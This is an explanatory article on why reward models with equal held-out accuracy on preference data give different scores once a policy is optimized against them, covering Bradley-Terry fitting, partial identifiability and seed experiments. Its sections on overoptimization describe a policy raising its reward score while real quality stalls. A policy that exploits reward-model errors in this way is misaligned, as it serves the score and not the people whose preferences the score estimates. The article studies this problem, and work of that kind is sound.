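# Underspecified reward models: equal accuracy on preference data, different scores under optimization

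## Reward models, preference data and the meaning of underspecification

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score that estimates how much people would like it. Developers train the reward model on preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred, so that it reproduces those choices. They then improve a second language model, called the policy, by adjusting it so that its answers score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with ChatGPT. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

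People can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write down what makes a summary good, so it is natural to ask them for comparisons. Optimizing a policy takes far more judgments than anyone could collect by hand, so a reward model trained on these comparisons supplies the rest.

Suppose a team trains two reward models on the same comparisons, and each scores the preferred answer higher in 70 percent of the comparisons held out for testing. The models have the same held-out accuracy, but they may still give different scores to answers unlike those in the comparisons, and optimizing a policy produces such answers. The general name for this condition is underspecification.

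### From a language model to a reward model

Building a reward model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network adjusts its weights to predict the next piece of text, or to fill in missing pieces, across a very large corpus. Most developers then add what Lambert describes as a small linear head, a single layer that turns the network's internal representation of the end of the answer into one number. The head has one weight for each dimension of that representation, so it adds only hundreds or thousands of weights to the hundreds of millions or billions the network learned before any training on comparisons.

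To connect scores with choices, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers answer y2 to answer y1 at

p(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

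Take y1 with a score of 0.4 and y2 with a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model gives y2 a 69 percent chance of being the one a person picks. Training looks for weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In symbols it maximizes the average, over all comparisons, of

log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)),

where y+ is the answer the person preferred and y− the other one. If the person did pick y2, the loss on this comparison (the negative of that logarithm) is 0.37. If the person picked y1, the loss is 1.17, and the training step pulls the two scores towards each other more than twice as hard as it would have pushed them apart. Only the difference enters the formula. Scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would give exactly the same probability and the same loss.

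Random choices enter a reward model's training at two points, and researchers control each with a seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The pretraining seed sets the network's initial weights and the sample of text that pretraining draws from the corpus. The fine-tuning seed governs the later and much shorter training on preference data, typically the initial weights of the head and the order of the comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of the two seeds in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each of the five networks with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. These models are small by 2026 standards, and their size made the experiment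 practical, because each new pretraining seed requires repeating pretraining, while a new fine-tuning seed takes little compute.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer samples n answers from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the process more selective.

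The usual measure of how far such a selection has moved from the original policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one concentrates on answers that are rare under the other. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so best-of-16 stays within about 1.8 nats of the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took n as far as 60,000, where the bound is about 10 nats. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n moves the policy only gradually as n increases, and each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

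RLHF in the narrow sense retrains the policy itself. The algorithm samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and repeats this many times. Left alone it can wander a long way, so the usual objective includes a KL penalty:

maximize, over policies π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_sft).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them, and π_sft is the starting policy, which developers have normally trained to imitate good example answers. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_sft. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this kind of objective in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and the form of the objective has changed little since.

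The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards answers whose scores are too high, but it does not correct those scores, and it penalizes real improvements just as much. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty acted like stopping training earlier, and that it did not improve the quality of the answers at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

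A more recent line of work replaces the penalty with a fixed budget K for the KL divergence and asks how large the budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons, M. They prove, in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

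σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The predicted growth with M also fitted their experiments closely (R² between 97 and 99 percent). In those experiments a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the reward models under test had between 0.6 and 4 billion.

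### What underspecification means

The term comes from work on machine learning in general. A pipeline is the full procedure that trains and validates a model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can return "many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". Because the term describes the procedure, inspecting a single trained model cannot show whether it applies. Testing for underspecification means running the procedure again with a change that should not matter, such as a new seed, and checking what else changes.

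In their clearest example, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognizing objects in photographs, on the same images with the same code, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images, the fifty copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of those images, the mean fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier two standard deviations above the mean would get about one pixelated image in four right, and one two standard deviations below would get about one in seven. This spread is the evidence of underspecification, because it is 24 times as wide as on the ordinary images and the ordinary test did not reveal it. The lower mean shows only that pixelated images are hard for this kind of network.

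They also pretrained BERT, an earlier Google language model, with five seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times. *Helping or Herding?*, which D'Amour and Heller co-wrote, applies much the same design to reward models. It found that the scores of reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy diverge once a policy is optimized against one of them.

Research on model multiplicity studies the same kind of arbitrariness. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers from this literature. The central concept is the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that a developer could not tell apart by the chosen performance measures. Two models in the set exhibit multiplicity if they differ by more than some threshold on another measure. The review gives the random seed as an example of an arbitrary choice whose effect a developer can usually learn only by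 training the model. Much of this work concerns conflicting predictions on inputs that resemble the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) reserves "underspecification" for models that differ on inputs unlike the training data, while the definition proposed in *Systemizing Multiplicity* covers both cases. "Underspecification" suits reward models better because their harmful disagreements mostly concern kinds of answers that are missing from the preference data.

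### Inaccuracy, noise and a reward the model cannot express

A reward model with 70 percent held-out accuracy gets 30 percent of the test comparisons wrong, which is ordinary inaccuracy and visible in the test result. That result doesn't show how much two such models have in common. They may fail on the same 30 percent or on entirely different comparisons, in which case they disagree on 60 percent of the test set. Higher accuracy narrows that range on the test set but doesn't limit disagreement elsewhere. The accuracies of the fifty image classifiers agreed to a tenth of a point on the standard test.

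Part of what looks like inaccuracy is noise in the labels. People disagree with one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Aouad and colleagues model this with a noise scale that divides the score difference before it enters the sigmoid. With a scale of 1, the difference of 0.8 in the earlier example gives the better answer a 69 percent chance of winning; with a scale of 4, the chance drops to 55 percent. Even a reward model with exactly the right scores would then disagree with the label in 45 percent of such comparisons. Asking more people about the same pair averages out this noise, but underspecification remains even when the labels are perfectly consistent, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. In their simplified model, the quality of one answer carries no information about another, so the estimate for every other answer stays at the average,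 however reliable the labels are. Real answers resemble one another, so a reward model can extrapolate, but several extrapolations may fit the same labels equally well.

It is harder to separate underspecification from misspecification, the case in which no setting of the weights reproduces human judgment. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat misspecification as normal, since the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions that the reward model can represent. Training then finds the best approximation for the answers in the preference data. Different weights would best approximate the true reward for a later policy's answers, and training would not find them even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

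Underspecification can occur without any of this. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook epidemic model whose equations are exactly right and whose only unknowns are the transmission rate and how long a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the infectious period, so early case counts determine that difference and little else. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.4 a day with five infectious days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15 percent.

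Training with different random seeds gives a rough way to tell misspecification from underspecification. If misspecification were the only problem and data were plentiful, every run should reach much the same approximation, so the resulting reward models would make much the same errors. If the data fit several solutions, different seeds can produce reward models that give different scores. Real reward models presumably have both problems, and the proportions matter in practice because an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one, can average out only the errors its members do not share.

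### Testing on one set of answers, scoring another

Held-out comparisons come from the same pool as the training comparisons. In the standard recipe, that pool consists of answers sampled from the starting policy, but in practice the answers often match that policy less closely. One dataset in *Helping or Herding?* contains answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy being optimized was a different, much smaller model. So the held-out answers differ somewhat from those the reward model scores in use, even before optimization begins.

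Optimization then widens the difference in scores between reward models that are equally accurate on preference data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes classifiers for eye disease whose accuracy on images from a new type of camera varied more with the training seed than ordinary test results would suggest. Optimizing a policy is a harsher test than changing the camera, because it comes close to picking out the inputs that the model gets wrong. Training makes an answer more probable solely because it has a high score, even if the score is undeserved. The new inputs also depend on the reward model, so two teams that start from the same policy and the same comparisons will generally end up scoring different answers if their reward models were trained with different seeds.

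The symptom of underspecification is overoptimization, in which the policy's reward score keeps rising while its quality by an independent measure stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shift in the policy's answers as it trains, and they test that explanation with a remedy. At intervals, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to produce. This improved the final policy on a summarization task and a chatbot task without new human labels. The method can only reweight answers already in the preference data, and the weights become erratic as the policy moves away from those answers. A held-out test on the original comparisons is limited in the same way, because it doesn't include the new answers that the policy produces during optimization.

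## What comparisons between answers can and cannot determine

Comparisons constrain only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, but a reward model scores any answer to any prompt. The scores that the comparisons don't determine depend on the starting weights, the network architecture and the training procedure.

### The set of reward functions that fit

A reward function is any rule that assigns a number to every answer to every prompt, and a trained reward model is one such function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two reward functions fit a set of comparisons equally well if they give the same score difference for every compared pair. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the reward functions compatible with the evidence.

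Suppose many people judge one pair and 69 percent of them choose y2. The feasible set then contains every function that scores y2 0.8 above y1, however it scores other answers. If the evidence is only that y2 is at least as good as y1, the set is much larger, since it contains every function that does not score y1 higher. Each further comparison removes the functions that don't fit it, and training returns one of those that remain. Lazzati and Metelli object that most methods treat this arbitrary pick as the true reward, and they propose choosing whatever does best in the worst case over the whole set.

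The uncertainties that the comparisons leave differ in whether more comparisons, collected in the same way, would settle them and in whether they can change which of two answers to a prompt scores higher.

| What the comparisons leave open | Would more data of the same kind settle it? | Can it change which answer wins? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt constant: a number added to every answer to one prompt | No | No |
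| Uncompared difference: a difference between answers that never occurs within a compared pair | No | Yes |
| Weakly determined difference: one that occurs in compared pairs, but too rarely to overcome the noise | Yes, perhaps slowly | Yes |

### Prompt constants

Take a reward function r and add a number C(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

For two answers to the same prompt, the number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

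r′(x, y2) − r′(x, y1) = r(x, y2) + C(x) − r(x, y1) − C(x) = r(x, y2) − r(x, y1).

A reward model's predicted probabilities and loss stay the same if a constant is added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. More comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot determine that constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. An answer with a score of 3 to one prompt may be worse than an answer with a score of 1 to another.

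A prompt constant also leaves the optimized policy unchanged. In best-of-n, all n answers gain the same amount, so the same one wins. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the best possible policy as

π(y | x) = π_sft(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding C(x) multiplies every numerator by exp(C(x)/λ). It multiplies their sum by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

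The constants added to each model's scores matter when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores y1 at 2 and y2 at 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1.5. If the developer takes the lower of the two scores for each answer, y1 gets 0 and y2 gets 1, so y2 ranks first. Adding 10 to both scores from the second model doesn't change its fit to the preference data, but the lower scores become 2 and 1, so y1 ranks first. If the developer averages the scores instead, y2 ranks first in both cases.

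Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity in the absolute level of the scores by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. If a prompt has a single pair with scores of 100.4 and 101.2, the penalty shifts them to −0.4 and 0.4, which keeps the difference of 0.8. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, do not need this correction.

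### Differences that no comparison covers

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of raters who compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs. The data then don't determine how the scores of one group relate to those of the other. More generally, a fixed list of answers can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each answer and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The comparisons determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, exactly when a path along the arrows leads from every answer to every other. With two separate groups, raising every score in one group by the same amount doesn't change how well the scores fit the data, and more comparisons of poems make only the poems' scores more precise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if choices follow the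 Bradley-Terry model, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the right probability for the pairs that the collection process produces, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs.

A neural reward model computes scores from features that many answers share, so comparisons between some answers also affect the scores of others. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the only weights that affect the loss on a pair are those of features that differ between the two answers. If a feature has the same value in both answers of every pair, its weight does not affect the loss at all.

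Let the reward be

reward = quality + w × (number of list items),

and suppose that the two answers in every training pair have the same number of list items. Take a pair with qualities of 1.8 and 1.0 and three list items each. With w = 0.5 the scores are 3.3 and 2.5. With w = −0.5 they are 0.3 and −0.5. The difference is 0.8 either way, and so is the probability that a person prefers the better answer. Every value of w fits the training pairs equally well. Held-out accuracy cannot tell the values apart either, because the held-out pairs also match on list items.

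Now suppose the policy produces two answers with different numbers of list items. Answer A has quality 2 and no list, and answer B has quality 1 and four list items. With w = 0.5, B scores higher, 3 to 2. A scores higher with w = 0, by 2 to 1, and with w = −0.5, by 2 to −1. The ranking changes at w = 0.25, and the data provide no evidence about whether w should be above or below that value.

Training on the comparisons doesn't change w, because each update to w is proportional to the difference in list items, which is always zero. So w keeps its starting value, which may come from a random seed or from pretraining. Some developers add weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and would move w towards zero. Zero might be a sensible default, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

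A few comparisons between answers with different numbers of list items would be enough to estimate w, the reward per item. For example, people could compare twenty pairs of equally good answers in which one answer has four more items than the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives the answer with more items a probability of sigmoid(4w) of winning. It should win about 18 of the 20 comparisons if w = 0.5, about 10 if w = 0, and about 2 if w = −0.5. These counts vary by roughly two wins by chance, so twenty pairs are enough to distinguish the three cases. Another twenty thousand pairs with equal numbers of items would not help. The answers in the new pairs could also differ in quality, since the old comparisons already determine the quality difference and an analyst can adjust for it.

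Robotics researchers have built a method on this idea. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person first teaches by demonstration, for example by showing it how to carry a cup of coffee. People teaching this way attend to some features, such as the distance to a laptop, and neglect others, such as the distance to a bystander. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and asks which is better. A pair that matched on the neglected features would yield no information if the person judged by those features alone. In simulation, the method beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent when the number of questions was small. However, it starts from a list of candidate features. A team training a reward model for text has no complete list, and someone has to suspect that a feature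 matters before collecting pairs that vary it.

### The limit of infinite data

Researchers on reward learning call this problem partial identifiability and define it for unlimited data. In the account of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a data source is a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data it would generate if sampling never stopped. The data source is ambiguous between R1 and R2 if

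f(R1) = f(R2).

A function f maps each reward function to the preference data it would produce. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of that data can distinguish R1 from R2. A second function, g, maps each reward function to what the developer wants to compute from it, such as an optimized policy. The ambiguity does not affect the application if f(R1) = f(R2) always implies g(R1) = g(R2).

The two questions in the table are informal versions of these conditions. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine prompt constants, but those constants don't affect the result of best-of-n or KL-penalized optimization. Comparisons between answers with matching lists don't determine w, and the choice between answers A and B depends on w under any procedure.

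Weakly determined differences do not count as ambiguity in this theory, because unlimited data would settle them. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of finite data to future work. Underspecification is therefore broader than ambiguity, since a pipeline can be underspecified even when the reward is fully identifiable in theory.

Noisy judgments reveal more about reward than perfect ones. A judge who always picks the better answer produces the same record whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10. A judge whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model picks the better answer 52 percent of the time when the difference is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10, so repeated judgments of the same pair reveal the size of the difference. Best-of-n needs only the order of the answers, but the KL-penalized policy also depends on the sizes of the differences, since doubling every score has the same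 effect as halving the penalty weight λ.

This result depends on knowing how noisy the judgments are. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every judgment is equally noisy, which sets the unit of the scores. Some newer reward models also estimate the noise for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons then no longer determine the unit, because multiplying all the scores and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper proposes fixing this with labels that record whether a single answer clears each of two fixed thresholds.

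Wrong assumptions about the judges can cause larger errors. In the test with twenty pairs, the answers with longer lists might win 18 times because people value lists, or because people skim and pick whatever looks organized. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models choices that may reflect the reward, how much attention the judge paid, and a default that the judge falls back on without weighing the answers. It proves that for any set of rewards, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choices. More comparisons of the same kind do not help identify the reward, and neither does a larger reward model. The twenty pairs therefore determine w only if we assume that people chose by reward plus Bradley-Terry noise. Without that assumption, the pairs show only that people usually chose the answers with longer lists.

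Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same two difficulties in methods that infer a person's goals from behavior. They expect that every realistic model of human behavior will always be at least partly mistaken about how choices relate to goals, which is the second difficulty.

Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one environment and used in another. If the two environments lead to very different situations, they find that no guarantee is possible and that the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. Much the same applies to a reward model when the policy has moved far from the compared answers.

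### Differences that finite data settle only weakly

Pairs in real preference data will seldom match perfectly on any feature. Suppose that ten of 10,000 training pairs differ by one list item and the rest match. The data then contain very little information about w. If the quality differences are already known, each of the ten pairs adds at most 1/4 to the Fisher information. The standard error of the estimate is one over the square root of the total, or about 0.63, so values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 all remain plausible. With a million pairs in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.06, which is small enough to decide between answers A and B, since the winner changes at w = 0.25.

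The estimate of w is not precise enough for every answer. If B has forty list items instead of four, the winner changes at w = 0.025, which is well inside the remaining uncertainty. The data must determine w more precisely when the compared answers are further from the ones people judged. An estimate that is adequate for the starting policy can therefore be too imprecise for a policy that has learned to write long lists.

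Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity that covers both the weak case and the hopeless one. They call it connectivity. For two reward functions f and g, it relates their disagreement on compared pairs to their disagreement on the answers a developer cares about:

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g the model can represent, of
(average squared gap between f's and g's score differences on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g across the answers of interest to the same prompt).

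If two functions agree on every compared pair and differ elsewhere, as in the original list example, the numerator is zero and so is the connectivity. With ten informative pairs in 10,000, connectivity is small but positive. Adding a prompt constant to f doesn't affect connectivity, because it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the learned score differences. The bound is inversely proportional to the connectivity and, typically, to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a dataset with a tenth of the connectivity needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, which is consistent with their simulations, where accuracy was reliably poor at low connectivity but not always good at high connectivity.

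They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained a linear head on fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from one dataset at a time, and tested each version on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following answers. Another reward model supplied the test labels. Training on two datasets that emphasize safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, gave connectivities of 0.00009 and 0.00033 and accuracies of 74.8 and 74.0 percent. SHP had a connectivity of 0.0015 and an accuracy of 78.4 percent, while UltraFeedback itself had a connectivity of 0.0009 and an accuracy of 82.2 percent. Accuracy did not always rise with connectivity, and they attribute this to a second factor, the margin, which is the size of the score difference between two answers. Pairs with large margins keep their order even when the scores are somewhat wrong, and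 margins were larger for UltraFeedback than for SHP.

Labels are noisy and most training pairs receive only one, which further limits what comparisons can determine about score differences. If an answer won its single comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score lead grows, from 0.05 for a lead of 3 to 0.0003 for a lead of 8. *ResponseRank* notes that fitting such labels with no other restraint could push the differences towards infinity. In practice, a neural network gives similar answers similar scores, which keeps the differences finite. The size of a difference then depends partly on which answers the network treats as similar, and one label per pair does little to correct it.

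### Unbounded error at the lowest possible loss

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a reward model can have the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss while its error, the gap between its scores and the true reward, is arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, a model answers a prompt sometimes with step-by-step reasoning and sometimes directly. Raters compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Adding a number M to the true reward of every step-by-step answer and subtracting M from that of every direct answer does not change the difference within any compared pair, so the loss stays the same. Every score is then wrong by M, which can be any number.

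The algebra holds for any number of comparisons within the two groups, provided that no comparison crosses between them. Suppose raters compare a step-by-step answer with a direct answer of equal true quality. If a rater picks the direct answer, a shift of M = 5 produces a loss of about 10 on that pair alone. If a rater picks the step-by-step answer, that would limit shifts in the opposite direction, and many judgments of the pair would determine M closely.

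The reward model must also be able to shift the scores of one group of answers to this prompt without changing any other scores. The construction treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. If raters compared step-by-step answers with direct ones on other prompts, the network may apply what it learned there to this prompt.

Finally, nothing else in training may penalize large scores. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use against prompt constants would do so. It grows with the square of the sum of a pair's scores, and a step-by-step pair whose scores summed to zero now sums to 2M. The penalty bounds the error but doesn't make the scores right, because it pulls both groups towards zero. This amounts to assuming that the compared answers in one group are about as good as those in the other.

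Even where all these conditions hold, an unbounded error does not mean unbounded harm. Adding M to the score of every answer to a prompt produces an error of M but leaves the policy unchanged. In the formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive for the lost quality, the error enters as exp(error/λ) divided by its average over answers, and that ratio is 1 whenever every answer has the same error.

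The shift between groups changes the policy by multiplying the odds of a step-by-step answer over a direct one by exp(2M/λ). If the right policy would use each half the time, then with λ = 1 and M = 2 the odds become about 55 to 1. As M grows, the policy approaches one that never answers directly, and further increases in M then have almost no effect. The damage is at most what the direct answers would have contributed, and it is small if step-by-step answers really are better.

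In the example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, rating how much better one answer is than another within a group would not determine the shift, because the shift cancels from those differences too. They nevertheless recommend that developers collect such ratings, since they attribute the problem to comparisons recording only which answer is better. *ResponseRank* presents a method that infers the strength of a preference from signals such as how quickly people decide, and notes that it has the same limitation. The example lacks a link between the groups, which either an ordinary comparison across them or ratings of single answers on a common scale would supply.

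Monteiro Paes and colleagues list other ways in which separate groups could arise, such as collecting helpful answers and refusals in different batches, and name HH-RLHF as a dataset built this way. They do not measure how often real datasets lack a link between groups. Pukdee and colleagues measured low but nonzero connectivity for HH-RLHF, which suggests that the data weakly determined such shifts for their linear head. Connectivity is the smallest ratio over every pair of functions, so it can only be equal or lower for a network that trains all its weights, which can represent more functions than a linear head.

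## How much equally accurate reward models disagree

Experiments are needed to measure how far apart reward models end up when the preference comparisons leave some score differences undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues published the founding experiment in 2023 and revised it in 2024. Later studies have mostly repeated the fine-tuning half of that experiment on newer models.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

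For each of three tasks, the team trained 25 T5 reward models of each size, five from each pretraining seed. The first task was to score summaries of Reddit posts, and the reward models learned from human comparisons of such summaries. The second was to score replies in a dialogue with an assistant. The team used half of that dataset's 44,000 comparisons to train the reward models and the other half to prepare the policy. The third was to score short news summaries for factual consistency with the article, and its reward models learned from labels on single examples rather than comparisons.

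The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 models on validation data, in percent, with the standard deviation across them.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

A developer who saw only these figures would have little reason to pick one of the 25 over another. The figures make the models look slightly better than they are, because the team used the same validation data to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, but this presumably helped all 25 by a similar amount.

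The team also trained one reward model per task on T5-XXL, the largest T5, as an evaluator. The evaluator for Reddit summaries reached 79.5 percent accuracy, 8 points more than the average model with 3 billion parameters.

### Choosing among 64 summaries

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the scores using best-of-n. For each Reddit post, a policy wrote up to 64 summaries, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The other 24 reward models, four of which shared the picking model's pretraining seed, then scored that pick.

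With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the average summary scored 0.673. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.881 under the model that picked it, 2.631 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.349 under models with a different one. The next table gives these figures for all model sizes, with n = 64 for the summaries and n = 32 for the dialogue task. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same answer.

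| Task and parameters | Average answer | Pick, by its own model | Pick, same pretraining seed | Pick, different pretraining seed | Same pick, same seed | Same pick, different seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.599 | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 59% | 30% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.785 | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 55% | 26% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 43% | 26% |
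| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.662 | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 55% | 32% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.727 | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 51% | 32% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.588 | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 47% | 35% |

Two models picking at random would choose the same answer 1.6 percent of the time with 64 answers and 3.1 percent of the time with 32. The reward models agree far more often than that, but two with different pretraining seeds still usually pick different answers.

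When reward models are not identical, the model that picks an answer will score it higher than the other models do. Each score has a part that all the models share and a part specific to one model. Picking the highest score favours answers whose model-specific part happens to be high, and the other models' scores don't include that part. The useful figure is therefore the fraction of the gain over the average summary that remains when other models score the pick. The gain is 2.881 − 0.673 = 2.208 when scored by the picking model, 1.676 (76 percent as much) when scored by models with a different pretraining seed, and 1.958 (89 percent) when scored by models with the same seed.

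If the scores of two models follow a joint bell curve with equal spreads, that fraction is the correlation between their scores for answers to the same prompt. The bell curve also gives the probability that the two models pick the same one of two answers:

1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π.

For a correlation of 0.76, the formula gives 77.5 percent agreement, and the models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 78.1 percent of such choices. For a correlation of 0.89, it gives 85 percent, and the observed agreement was 86 percent.

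The fraction hardly changes with n. For different pretraining seeds, it is 76 percent at both n = 2 and n = 64. The gap in scores widens from 0.15 to 0.53 over that range because the search goes further, while the models seem to disagree no more about the answers it finds. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the divergence to a shift in the answers. Their best-of-n figures are consistent with a simpler account, in which the models already disagreed at n = 2 and harder selection widened the gap in their scores. Reinforcement learning differs because it lowers the correlation as training proceeds.

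Larger reward models still disagree. Across three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, the fraction that carries over to a different pretraining seed goes from 80 to 74 to 76 percent on summaries, and from 78 to 79 to 81 percent on dialogue. Models that share a pretraining seed agree less as they grow. On summaries, the fraction falls from 94 to 92 to 89 percent, so the fine-tuning seed matters more in the larger models. All three sizes are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

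### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* that ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely different scores to the same answer. They first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with a single linear head on about 50,000 comparisons, and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. Then they froze the network, added nine more heads and trained only the heads for half a pass over the data. The ten reward models therefore share one internal representation and differ only in their heads, which have 20,480 trainable weights in total.

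In four parts of RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer ranged from 3 to 14. The median variance was above 3.8 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2.

Whether a spread of 2 across heads is large depends on the scale of the scores, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that published reward models differ widely in scale and range. Banerjee and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.3, which is the loss on a single comparison when the preferred answer leads by 1.05. The spread is about twice that lead. This is only a rough guide, because an average loss of 0.3 can combine many larger leads with some comparisons where the rejected answer scores higher.

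Some of this spread could come from prompt constants. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, notes that these constants can inflate the standard deviation unless training centres the scores around zero. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also examined the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, in which the constants cancel. The variance of that difference across the ten heads was well above zero, so the heads disagree about how much better one answer is than the other.

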